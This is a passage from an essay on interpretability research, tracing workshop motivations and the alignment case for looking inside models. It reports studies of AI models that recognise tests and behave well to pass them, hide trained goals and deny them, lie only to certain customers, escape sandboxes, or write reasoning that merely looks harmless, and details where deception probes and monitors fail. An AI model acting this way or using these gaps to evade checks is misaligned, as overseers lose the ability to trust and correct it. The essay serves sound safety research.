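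A scientist who followed the 2016 recipe with this network would have an excellent predictor but could learn nothing from it about gravity. Vafa and colleagues only observed how the network adapts to a new task, which doesn't rule out that it contained Newton's law without using it. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked inside the same network in *From Kepler to Newton* and found this unlikely. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and left the network to learn which bins are next to each other. It learned this only roughly ($R^2$ of about 0.86), and without accurate positions for the planets it can't compute the distance between them, which Newton's law requires.

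Liu and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that the networks learned to recover from small errors. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given. A network given the last 100 positions represented the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). This is roughly Kepler's account of the planets, which describes the shape of an orbit without explaining it. A network given only the last two positions, which are enough to determine the next one under Newton's laws, represented the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well.

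This is a good reply to the claim that such networks can't learn physical laws. But the network that learned Kepler's ellipses made better predictions, because it was less sensitive to noise. Researchers who trained several networks and interpreted the most accurate one would have missed the force. Liu and colleagues already knew Newton's laws, so they knew that a short view of the orbit might lead a network to them, and they could find the force inside the network only by looking for it. As they point out, a scientist looking for an unknown law wouldn't have this advantage.

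In biology the results are mixed. Posner and colleagues report that researchers have found features in protein models that correspond to binding sites and other structures, but biologists already knew about these structures. In models of single cells, the attention patterns reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control which. Posner and colleagues conclude that interpretability research is about "the *model*, not the *world*", and that scientists should build explanatory structure into a model during training instead of hoping to extract it afterwards.

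Some defenders look for agreement between models. According to *Foundational values for foundation models* (2026), which discusses medical imaging, an explanation is more likely to reflect the causes of a disease if several independent models give it for the same kind of patient. Such agreement helps rule out accidents of training, but it doesn't help if the models all learned from the same hospital's X-rays, since they could all rely on the same tag.

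A better reply expects less of interpretability. Hu and colleagues treat whatever researchers find in a model as a hypothesis about the world, which they then have to test with new data or experiments, preferably without the model. For example, the crime model could suggest that burglaries spread along bus routes, and criminologists would check this in a city whose police did not contribute to the original records. The 2016 argument still holds in this weaker form, in which interpretability suggests possible new knowledge but the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

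### BlackboxNLP and curiosity about networks

BlackboxNLP's organisers have pursued the second aim since 2018. The workshop meets at conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science concerned with human language. Its first call, Linzen's (2018) *29.2149, Calls*, went out on a mailing list for linguists. Linzen wrote that neural networks had improved accuracy "at the cost of our understanding of the system". He asked what representations and computations a network learns, and invited people to study this with methods from psychology, linguistics and neuroscience. One suggested topic was using carefully chosen sentences to infer what rules of language a network had learned.

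The call describes a loss without explaining why it matters. The loss counts as a stated motivation only if understanding is valuable in itself, which Linzen's readers probably believed. Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen's (2019) report, *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, likewise describes the meeting's subject as the inner workings of language models and the representations they acquire.

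Later organisers changed the reason very little. BlackboxNLP (2019) opens almost identically but adds topics, including explaining single predictions and the question "How do we know that the analysis is valid?". BlackboxNLP (2020) uses the same opening, as does the call that Pinter (2021) sent out, *BlackboxNLP 2021 (at EMNLP)*. One invited talk in 2020 also took up the first aim, proposing that researchers use language models to study the brain and the brain to study language models.

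The organisers rewrote the opening in BlackboxNLP (2022), adding questions about what properties an interpretable model should have and how to build one. Mechanistic interpretability wasn't yet among the topics, but the workshop's site, BlackboxNLP (2022), lists Catherine Olsson of the AI company Anthropic as an invited speaker and introduces her by mentioning her "mechanistic interpretability paper" on attention heads that complete repeated phrases such as "Harry Potter".

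Mechanistic interpretability entered the topic list a year later, in BlackboxNLP (2023), as "reverse engineering approaches to understanding particular properties of neural models". It stayed on the list in BlackboxNLP (2024) and comes first in BlackboxNLP (2025), the version of the next call on the Association for Computational Linguistics site. That version also lists techniques for steering what a language model writes and "Insights into LLM Failures". The shorter list on BlackboxNLP's own 2025 site included neither of these two topics.

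None of the statements of purpose from 2018 to 2025 gives a harm as a reason for the research. The 2025 list comes closest by including failures as a topic, but the organisers didn't say what those failures might lead to. Hundreds of millions of people were using language models by then, yet the organisers were still asking much the same question as Linzen had in 2018. Some calls with more practical aims also include research driven by curiosity. For example, the 2024 mechanistic interpretability call listed "basic science" as a topic.

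### Whether a circuit is the only explanation

Mechanistic researchers usually explain what a network computes by describing a circuit, a set of components that together produce some behaviour, like Olsson's pairs of attention heads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a list of the concepts a model represents isn't enough, because a lot of behaviour comes from the way components in different layers interact. However, more than one circuit may fit the same behaviour.

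Suppose a tiny network outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on. It might check that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on. Or it might check whether the first is on without the second, or the second without the first. Both explanations are readable and give the right output in all four cases, so choosing between them requires looking inside the network. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked inside networks small enough to list every candidate explanation, but still couldn't settle on one. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, a single circuit had several interpretations, and several algorithms passed the causal tests that researchers use to match an algorithm to a network.

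These were toy networks, so *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined the same question in ordinary language models from three families, using questions in everyday language. The company Goodfire had argued that many individual neurons are already interpretable, and illustrated this with small groups of neurons taken from larger circuits. The study tested every subset of the group that such a demonstration would report, which would mean 1,023 tests for a group of ten neurons. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

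This helps somewhat with the second aim. When a model is confident, a researcher who reports one group of neurons has a better chance of describing the actual mechanism. When it is unsure, she should look for other groups before publishing. Even if the group is unique, finding it only identifies which neurons matter, and researchers still have to find out what those neurons do.

Hu and colleagues describe two ways to go wrong here. The first is to assume that a network uses any information that can be read off its activations, such as the subject of a sentence. Testing for such information has been among BlackboxNLP's topics since 2018, but networks often carry information that they don't use, so finding it doesn't show that it affects the output. Removing the information or switching off a component is a better test, but it can also mislead. When researchers switch off an attention head,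 later parts of the network often make up for some of the loss, by an amount that varies from one input to the next, so a small effect doesn't prove that the head was unimportant.

Méloux and colleagues discuss one reply, that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts what the network will do or lets people control it. This can satisfy an engineer who wants a chatbot to stop using a certain phrase. It is less satisfying to BlackboxNLP's organisers, who wanted to know what networks compute, because two explanations can predict equally well even if only one is true.

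Another possible reply is that both may be true. When a mouse prepares to move, both halves of its brain hold activity that predicts the movement. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers briefly silenced one half and its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover in time. The two halves were backing each other up, so it would have been a mistake to insist on a single location. If two circuits in a language model can each produce an answer, researchers can similarly disable one, then the other, then both.

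Hu and colleagues also note that the algorithm a network uses often stays fairly stable across training and model sizes, even when different components carry it out. A description of the algorithm might therefore be right even if a description of particular neurons is wrong. However, Méloux and colleagues found several algorithms that fitted the same network, which makes this less reassuring.

BlackboxNLP has a special track in 2026 for papers that try to reproduce well-known results. The organisers warn that popular methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, as Adebayo and colleagues found for some heat maps in 2018. They encourage authors to use random networks as a control and to report effect sizes. They also note that such work is usually hard to publish. This may be one reason their 2019 question, about how anyone knows that an analysis is valid,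 was still open seven years later.

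## Alignment: detecting deception and overseeing advanced systems

The auditor in Slack and colleagues' experiments had to allow for a dishonest company that built its model to produce harmless-looking explanations. Researchers in alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend, worry that the model itself may mislead the people testing it even when the company is honest. If a model can appear aligned when it isn't, developers may have to look inside it to check.

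### Why good behaviour might not be enough

Developers learn about a model mostly from what it does. They reward the answers they like during training, then put the model in difficult situations and see how it responds. Suppose training has produced a model that has an unintended goal and is capable enough to recognise a test. It has a reason to behave well during the test, because developers retrain or withdraw models that misbehave. An aligned model would behave well too, so good behaviour on the test doesn't show which kind of model the developers have.

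If both kinds of model are certain to pass, a pass is no evidence about which kind the developers have. If they thought beforehand that there was a one in ten chance of an unintended goal, they should still think so afterwards, even after a hundred more tests of the same sort. They need evidence that would differ between the two models, and the natural place to look for it is in the activations, since the two models produce the same answers for different reasons.

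There is good evidence that models can recognise tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team in December 2025, describes Anthropic's pre-release testing of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at noticing that it was being tested, and chose the most ethical action in order to pass.

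Researchers at Anthropic then used a steering vector for awareness of being tested, which is a direction in activation space that they can add or subtract while a model runs. They obtained it by comparing the activations from two contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

The 8% figure isn't a clean measurement of what the model would do unobserved, because subtracting a vector can have side effects. Google DeepMind's team says that ruling out these side effects is a core difficulty of such work. But the 0% figure was clearly misleading, and the researchers learned this by changing the model's activations.

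The argument also assumes that a model can't fake its activations as easily as its answers, and that researchers can read those activations well enough to notice deception. Most of the disagreement is about these two assumptions.

### The mechanistic calls, 2024 to 2026

In their introduction to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) at ICML, the organisers wrote that we know "concerningly little" about how increasingly capable models do what they do. They said this makes it difficult to rely on these models in "high-stakes situations" and to reason about or deal with cases where they "exhibit undesirable behavior".

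Neither consequence requires a deceptive model. The first is close to the argument from trust in the 2017 WHI abstract, and the second covers all the concerns of the debugging workshops. The organisers' suggested topics fit this milder reading. The practical problems they named were hallucinations, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions) and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). Sycophancy is arguably a mild relative of deception, but the organisers did not mention deception itself.

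They did mention the criticism that their field concentrates on "cherry-picked, toy tasks". They asked for cases in which mechanistic interpretability wins a "fair fight" against simpler methods, such as fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired behaviour).

Organisers first gave deception as a reason the following year. According to a copy of its home page, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) at NeurIPS was needed because the gap between what networks can do and what people understand limits our ability to predict their behaviour, ensure reliability and "detect sophisticated adversarial or deceptive behavior". This is clearly a stated motivation. "Adversarial" could refer to people who attack a model or to a model that works against its overseers, but "deceptive" is reasonably clear.

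Still, deception comes last in a list of three, in the middle of a paragraph that is otherwise about science. The organisers began by calling the mechanisms behind networks' decisions "a fundamental scientific challenge" and ended with "the deepest scientific mysteries in machine learning". They didn't explain what a deceptive model might do or why it would matter. Papers didn't have to help detect deception, either. In an email opening submissions, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop organisers welcomed any work that uses a network's internal states to understand it better.

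The home page for the ICML 2026 workshop, Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2026), has the sentence about deception unchanged. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno were less specific in the abstract on the conference website, where they wrote that our lack of understanding "causes significant issues for safety and scientific understanding". They appealed first to curiosity, saying that anyone who has used a neural network has probably wondered how it works. The wording became more explicit between 2024 and 2025 and then stayed the same, although agents misbehaved far more seriously in 2026 than before.

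### Other workshops of 2024 and 2025

Other organisers who worked on the same methods in those years did not mention deception. The call for NEMI (2024), the New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop held in Boston three weeks after the ICML meeting, invited work on "all aspects of interpretability" without giving a reason for it. But the programme included a half-hour panel on how mechanistic interpretability "can help keep AI safe and beneficial", moderated by Max Tegmark, who had also helped to organise the ICML workshop. The organisers evidently considered safety a reason for the research but saw no need to say so in the call.

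Two NeurIPS workshops that December had other concerns. Yadav (2024), in *[CFP] NeurIPS'24 Workshop*, announced a meeting on interpretable AI that would connect older research on readable models with methods for today's large ones. Its topics included mechanistic interpretability, applications in healthcare, physics and the earth sciences, and the "ethical and legal needs" for interpretable models in decision-making, so the older arguments from law and science were still in use. The MINT workshop (2024), on interventions in large models, asked for work on editing models' knowledge and behaviour and on efficient ways of customising them. Its organisers listed no risks, although deception would have fit the topic, since Anthropic's researchers changed activations to deal with Claude's awareness of tests.

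The Actionable Interpretability workshop at ICML (2025) was entirely about practical use. Its organisers wanted work on hallucinations, bias and adversarial robustness, and on applications in healthcare, finance and cybersecurity. They also asked for comparisons with fine-tuning and prompting, and for papers questioning whether interpretability should have to be useful at all.

Only one series of interpretability workshops turned to the topic of deception in 2025. A broader workshop on machine learning safety at NeurIPS had already raised the risks of advanced AI in 2022.

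### Amodei's case for urgency

The workshop organisers gave deception half a sentence, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had made the full case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He wrote that the way developers train AI makes it possible for systems to develop an ability to deceive people and an inclination to seek power, without anyone programming either. Developers can look for these tendencies by talking to a model, but he compared this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may produce an informative answer but not one to rely on.

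He also wanted evidence to settle the argument over whether models would deceive people or seek power. He thought nobody had solid evidence of either outside somewhat artificial experiments, partly because researchers couldn't "catch the models red-handed". That left theoretical arguments, which some people find compelling and others laughable, and he sympathised with both reactions. Researchers could give sceptics evidence by showing a deceptive plan inside a model, or might reassure worried people by searching thoroughly and finding none.

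This part of his essay is now dated. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) begins with recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their sandboxes (the closed environments meant to contain them), hacked companies and governments, and tried to mislead people. Researchers no longer need to look inside a model to show that agents sometimes act against their overseers' wishes, but overseers still need to know which models will do so, and when.

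Amodei hoped for something like a brain scan that would very probably reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power and its weaknesses to jailbreaks. He thought developers should treat the scan as an independent test and be very hesitant to train a model on the results. If they train a model until a lie detector stops reacting, the model may have stopped lying, or it may now lie in a way the detector misses. Wang and colleagues had a mild version of this problem with attention-based explanations of their hate-speech filters.

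Amodei would "bet strongly" that interpretability could reliably diagnose problems in very advanced AI within five to ten years, but he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei recommended more research, transparency rules for AI companies, and restrictions on selling chips to China, which he thought might give democracies a lead they could use to get interpretability right.

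He also gave most of the older reasons. He wrote that opacity legally prevents lenders from using some models for mortgages and keeps AI out of safety-critical work, and that interpretability can help biologists learn from models of DNA and proteins. But he used these reasons to support a case mainly about powerful AI, whereas early workshop organisers had offered them as sufficient in themselves.

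In a footnote, Amodei expressed concern about reports, which he qualified with "if true", that ICML had rejected a very popular workshop on mechanistic interpretability for reasons that seemed like pretexts. He presumably meant a proposal for 2025, since the series met at ICML in 2024 and 2026 but not in 2025. The organisers would have written that proposal within about a year of the 2024 call, and it might have shown whether they were already citing deception as a reason to study interpretability.

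### Nanda's objection

In May 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team and has helped to organise all three mechanistic workshops, published *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. In it he rejected an argument he used to accept, that we must rely on interpretability because a sufficiently capable deceptive model could give its testers whatever answers they want. He agreed that such a model could do this, but he thought people who made the argument were making an "isolated demand for rigor", because they held tests of behaviour to a standard that interpretability can't meet either.

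He gave several reasons. Networks store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, which researchers call superposition. The tools for separating these concepts are inaccurate and miss some of them, and researchers can't easily tell how much they have missed because nobody knows a network's true contents. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy special cases alongside their tidier mechanisms. And a capable enough model might learn to arrange its computations so that researchers can't read them with a particular tool.

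Nanda's most important point was that finding a mechanism for deception is informative, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the model has none, because the researcher may have overlooked it. He asked whether ruling it out would require understanding 90% of the model, or 99%, or 99.99%. This is a serious problem for Amodei's brain scan, because a company would mostly use it to conclude that a model is safe to release.

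One reader replied that understanding 99.9% of a model might be enough, because researchers could then run only the part they understood and leave out the rest, where any deception would have to be. Another reader pointed out that researchers were still far from that level of understanding. The best explanations so far had accounted for perhaps 20% to 50% of the behaviour of the tiny parts of models they were meant to explain.

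A different reply supports Amodei. Methods that only look at behaviour have done well in experiments, but on models that had received little training in seeming friendly. Companies put much more effort into what their products say, so a real product's answers may be less informative than those of the experimental models, and its activations relatively more informative. Nanda agreed in principle but thought some behavioural tests could still work, such as asking many copies of a model the same question and looking for inconsistencies.

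Nanda still wanted researchers to pursue interpretability. He wanted overseers to combine several imperfect methods that fail in different ways, starting with internal checks that need few resources and trigger more intensive ones. He expected no combination to be highly reliable against AI far more intelligent than people, and suggested defining "highly reliable" roughly as a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He also corrected his own post to say that Amodei hadn't quite claimed interpretability was the *only* reliable path. He and Amodei disagree more about what a company could justifiably believe after a clean result than about whether to do the research.

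### Auditing games

Researchers can test the argument by hiding something in a model and seeing whether investigators find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, even where those programs were mistaken. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data discovered the objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

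Amodei cited this game as a sign of progress, noting that some teams had used interpretability tools productively. But the successful teams could also search the training data, and searching it by meaning was a good alternative to the main interpretability tool. So the game is better evidence that auditors need full access to a model than that they need interpretability.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results from a much larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They built 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and combined each method with a weaker and a stronger form of training against confessing.

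The investigator was another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right. They ran every combination of target and tool 16 times.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
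| None | 35.5% |
| Target continues raw text, many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's next message, many varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Investigator supplies the start of the answer, many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. In each, a second AI model wrote a large and varied batch of prompts. The same techniques without the second model did no better than ordinary chat, so the tools probably worked because the prompts were varied.

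Interpretability tools helped on the easiest group of targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. The five internal tools averaged a 46.9% success rate on these targets, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. The tools made almost no difference on targets that had learned from example conversations. On targets with the stronger training against confessing, tools that had helped on easier targets often made the investigator perform worse.

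Several of these researchers work at Anthropic, which has invested more in interpretability than most companies, so they had no obvious motive to produce this result. But it isn't a fair test of Amodei's argument, because he was worried about models that behave well in every test. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that every target displayed its hidden behaviour more than an untrained model did, and some, like the flatterers, displayed it in ordinary conversation, so an investigator who tries enough prompts can expect to see it.

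The investigator may also have been part of the problem. Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers evaluated them separately, but the investigator neglected them, couldn't tell the evidence from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion from it. A more capable investigator might do better with the same tools.

### Simple probes and sparse autoencoders

Other researchers have used probes, small classifiers trained on a network's activations, to try to detect deception as it happens. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, as the apartment model did with bathrooms and floor area.

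In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained such a probe on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They used pairs of examples, with an instruction to be honest in one and to deceive in the other. They then tested the probe on more realistic deception, including cases where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test. They measured its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. The result was between 0.96 and 0.999, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a threshold that flagged 1% of conversations unrelated to deception, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers. The researchers still judged it insufficient as a robust defence.

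Later work supports their caution. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that deception probes often flag harmless fiction and role-play, so they may be detecting something broader than deception, such as the difference between factual and creative writing.

Linear probing is older and simpler than the reverse engineering that gave mechanistic interpretability its name. That field's main hope in 2024 was the sparse autoencoder, which represents a network's activations as a combination of a few items from a very large dictionary. Ideally, each item, called a feature, corresponds to one concept that people can understand. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one of its models, and Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion.

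In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a direct comparison of the two, in which they tried to detect harmful user requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 others, which came from different datasets and used jailbreaks absent from training. They expected the sparse autoencoder to do better on the new examples, because a detector that uses only a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

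The reverse happened. A linear probe on the raw activations scored 0.999 on the new examples. A detector based on a single feature couldn't fit the training examples properly. A detector based on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new examples. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

The task was to detect the user's intentions, not the model's, so it doesn't directly concern deception. But Smith and colleagues mention that Apollo also found linear probes better than sparse autoencoders for detecting deceptive behaviour.

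Sparse autoencoders did have one success in the study, which was to reveal a flaw in the data. This recalls Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument that explanations are for faults nobody thought to define. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. The harmless examples included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions, so any detector could have used punctuation to help tell them apart. The researchers removed this difference before comparing the methods, which helped the linear probe as well. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods can find such accidental patterns about as well.

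### The pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and by December 2025 it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main aim. Its researchers wrote that they were disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including their own. They wanted to choose problems that matter for the safety of very advanced AI, try the simplest method first, and measure success on a concrete task, such as discovering a model's hidden goal. They called this "pragmatic interpretability" and admitted that much of it isn't mechanistic interpretability.

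Their main example was Anthropic's work on test awareness. The researchers understood very little of what was happening inside the model, yet one steering vector from a single pair of prompts worked, and sparse autoencoders worked no better. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) used the same example. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he had already called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as a simple and boring technique that works.

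Researchers could do well on the task without making progress on the problem it stands for, a risk the team raised themselves. A lie detector that reacts only when a model explicitly reasons "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives people strategically. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026), a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the approach "quietly broken" because it judges research by such measures. Its author concedes that the alternative is hard to argue for, because it means trusting that real understanding of networks will prove useful in ways nobody can specify in advance.

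If workshops justify interpretability research by the need to detect deception, and a simple probe detects more of it than a reverse-engineered circuit does, then that justification favours probes. Researchers who want complete understanding must then justify it with either the argument from science or evidence that probes will fail on more capable models. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the 2026 workshop's programme around this debate.

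### Catching a lie that looks like the truth

Until 2026, most tests of lie detectors used lies that a careful reader of the conversation could usually have spotted too, so the tests couldn't show that evidence from inside the model was necessary. Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, addressed this problem in October 2026.

They defined a knowing falsehood as a statement that the model believes to be false. Some are apparent from the text, as when an agent runs a program, gets an error and reports success. Others can't be identified from the text alone. If a model denies having a hidden goal, a reader can't tell whether it is lying without knowing whether it has one.

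The researchers collected 163,016 transcripts and trained probes on 152,980 of them. Nearly all the transcripts contained falsehoods of the first kind or honest equivalents. The researchers built ensembles of simple probes and also larger probes that combine information from several layers of the network and many words. In most tests they added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", filled in "Yes" and then "No" as the model's reply, and compared the probe's scores for the two replies.

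The first experiments used agents that had an ordinary computing task and, in some runs, secret instructions to carry out a harmful one as well. The best probe scored 98.7% on one set of these tasks, compared with 97.7% for the best AI monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The difference was larger when the threshold was strict enough to limit false alarms to 1% of harmless steps. At that threshold, one probe on the largest Qwen3.5 model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than the monitor did, at a small fraction of the cost. These results are a good practical argument for probes, although a monitor that reads only text already does fairly well on these tasks.

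The hidden goals are a better test of whether developers need to examine a model's internals. The researchers used eight versions of a model, each trained to pursue a secret goal and deny it. One, for example, made up citations in answers about AI safety. They asked each version about its own goal and about goals it didn't have, and removed its reasoning from the transcript, so a true denial could look the same as a false one. Probes separated true from false denials with scores between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the versions, 81% and 83% for two more, and 63% for the last. Earlier the same year, Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective on seven of these versions.

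This is the strongest evidence so far for the alignment argument, but one comparison in the paper weakens it. The researchers also tried a method that doesn't use the activations. They asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. Even a model that always denies lying may give an admission a slightly higher probability when it has lied than when it hasn't. Over the eight versions, this method had a median score of 91.3%, and the probe had 90.8%. A company that runs the model could use this method without any interpretability research, though a user who sees only the words could not.

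Some models developed in China make false statements about politically sensitive subjects. These were a more natural test of the probes, because FAR.AI had not trained the models to lie about politics. The probes scored at least 98% at detecting these lies on all but the smallest model. The researchers used only answers that another AI model had judged clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, which made the task easier.

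### A model that lies only to some customers

The eighth hidden-goal model is the most worrying. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to recommend Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, to business customers who asked about renting computer chips, and to deny doing so. It behaved normally for customers on the free tier. When the model was serving a business customer, the probe caught 94% of its false denials, with false alarms on 2% of honest ones. When the model was asked the same question about the same goal while serving a free-tier customer, the probe caught 2%, no better than chance.

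The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free customers, and that this persona in some sense believes it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe works correctly, because there is no lie to detect. But the probe doesn't help an auditor who happens to test the model as a free customer.

The argument for examining a model's internals was that the model might behave well during a test and badly later. If its activations also change with the circumstances, a probe applied during the test can miss the problem, just as questioning the model can. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept that this limits the use of probes for auditing models before release. It limits monitoring less, because there the probe runs all the time and would be running when the business customer asks.

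False alarms are a separate problem for monitoring. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested linear probes on agents under pressure to deceive. The probe for falsified information scored 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when set to allow false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% when set to allow them on 1%. Suppose a company's agents produce a million harmless turns and a hundred deceptive runs. At the stricter setting, staff would have to check about 10,000 false alarms to catch about 19 of the deceptive runs.

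The agents were Google's Gemini models, but the researchers got the activations for these probes by running the agents' transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash. The result therefore shows little about what could be learned from the deceiving model's own internals.

### When models stop showing their reasoning

For now, the main alternative to looking inside a model is to read the chain of thought that many models write before they answer. Another AI model can check it for signs of bad intentions. In 2025 Nanda thought this was an easier way to make progress than interpretability. A reader who replied to *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* doubted that this method would keep working, because future models might reason in ways that nobody can observe.

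The evidence since then favours the doubter. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a report for the UK government's AI Security Institute, drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how AI systems might become harder to audit before release, monitor during use and investigate after an incident. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe visible reasoning as fragile, because models can do more and more without it and developers have repeatedly put pressure on it by accident during training. A model rewarded for how its reasoning reads may learn to write reasoning that merely looks harmless.

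This makes the alignment argument for interpretability stronger than when Nanda criticised it, mainly because the best alternative has become weaker. It increases the need for internal evidence but doesn't improve that evidence. It also explains why Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probes with monitors that couldn't read the agent's reasoning, since they expect that future overseers won't be able to read it either.

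## When catastrophic-risk language first appeared and how explicit it became

The organisers of the 2025 mechanistic interpretability workshop wanted to detect deceptive models, but they didn't say what such a model might do. Some organisers of safety workshops had been much more explicit in 2022, when they offered prize money for papers that discussed existential risk (x-risk), the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

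When catastrophic-risk language first appeared depends on what counts. In 2016, safety workshop organisers were writing about autonomous systems that might not share people's values. They connected that problem with interpretability in 2019 and named existential risk in 2022. Interpretability was at most one topic among many at these workshops. No workshop devoted to interpretability seems to have named catastrophic or existential risk by the end of 2025.

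### Five levels of danger

There is no standard way to measure how explicit a call for papers is about danger, so the levels here are home-made:

- ordinary harm: an application hurts or wrongs someone in everyday use, for example through a bad diagnosis or a car crash
- general safety: the organisers appeal to the safety of AI, or to high stakes, without describing a particular danger
- misalignment: advanced or autonomous systems pursue the wrong goals or mislead the people overseeing them
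- catastrophe: AI does harm on a very large scale, beyond the failure of a single application
- existential risk: AI causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects

Each text is placed at the highest level stated in its organisers' own words, and a phrase that could fit two levels counts as the lower one. This rule probably understates what some organisers had in mind. For example, the 2017 interpretability symposium listed "safe AI" among the areas its research would benefit. The phrase could mean anything from better brakes to preventing human extinction, so it counts only as general safety.

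The levels rank kinds of danger, not how bluntly people write about them. In the ICML 2017 workshop book, the description of a workshop on self-driving cars includes the question "How to achieve near-zero fatality?" and lists explainability among the field's requirements. The WHI abstract in the same book contains nothing as stark about deaths. But car crashes are still ordinary harm, however many there are, because each is the failure of one application.

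A keyword search would also produce false matches. The word "catastrophic" appears in that workshop book in the description of a meeting on lifelong learning, but only as part of "catastrophic forgetting", the tendency of a neural network to lose old skills while it learns new ones.

### Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, 2016

In *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, written soon after the conference, Victoria Krakovna (2016) said that the workshop on interpretable machine learning and a symposium on machine learning and the law "focused on near-term AI safety issues", while Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild "also covered long-term problems". Krakovna later helped organise the Safe Machine Learning workshop.

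Krakovna then described six papers relevant to long-term safety. Three came from the Reliable Machine Learning workshop. None came from the interpretability workshop or was about interpretability. Most were about inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring what people want from what they do. She hoped for more variety the following year.

One of the six, by Zachary Lipton and others, can also mislead keyword searches, because it uses "catastrophe" to mean a disastrous outcome for one program at one task. It deals with programs that learn by trial and error, forget their early mistakes and eventually repeat them. The researchers added a second model that predicts how likely a situation is to lead to a catastrophe within a certain number of steps. Krakovna thought the work relevant to long-term safety, but readers can't infer that from the word alone.

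Her verdict on the interpretability workshop fits the organisers' abstract. Wilson, Kim and Herlands wanted insight into data and mentioned no harm that interpretability would prevent, so the abstract falls below the lowest level.

The Reliable Machine Learning organisers were more explicit, though less so than "long-term problems" might suggest. The series had begun at ICML in New York on 23 June 2016, the same day as the first WHI. In *CfP: ICML Workshop on Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, the call for that meeting, Steinhardt, Dietterich and colleagues (2016) wanted to ensure that AI systems are "robust and beneficial in the long run". They asked how people could monitor large systems well enough to "judge for themselves" whether the systems still worked, and how to give people tools to intervene. But the applications they named were self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants.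 "In the long run" is at most a hint of catastrophic risk, so this call counts as general safety.

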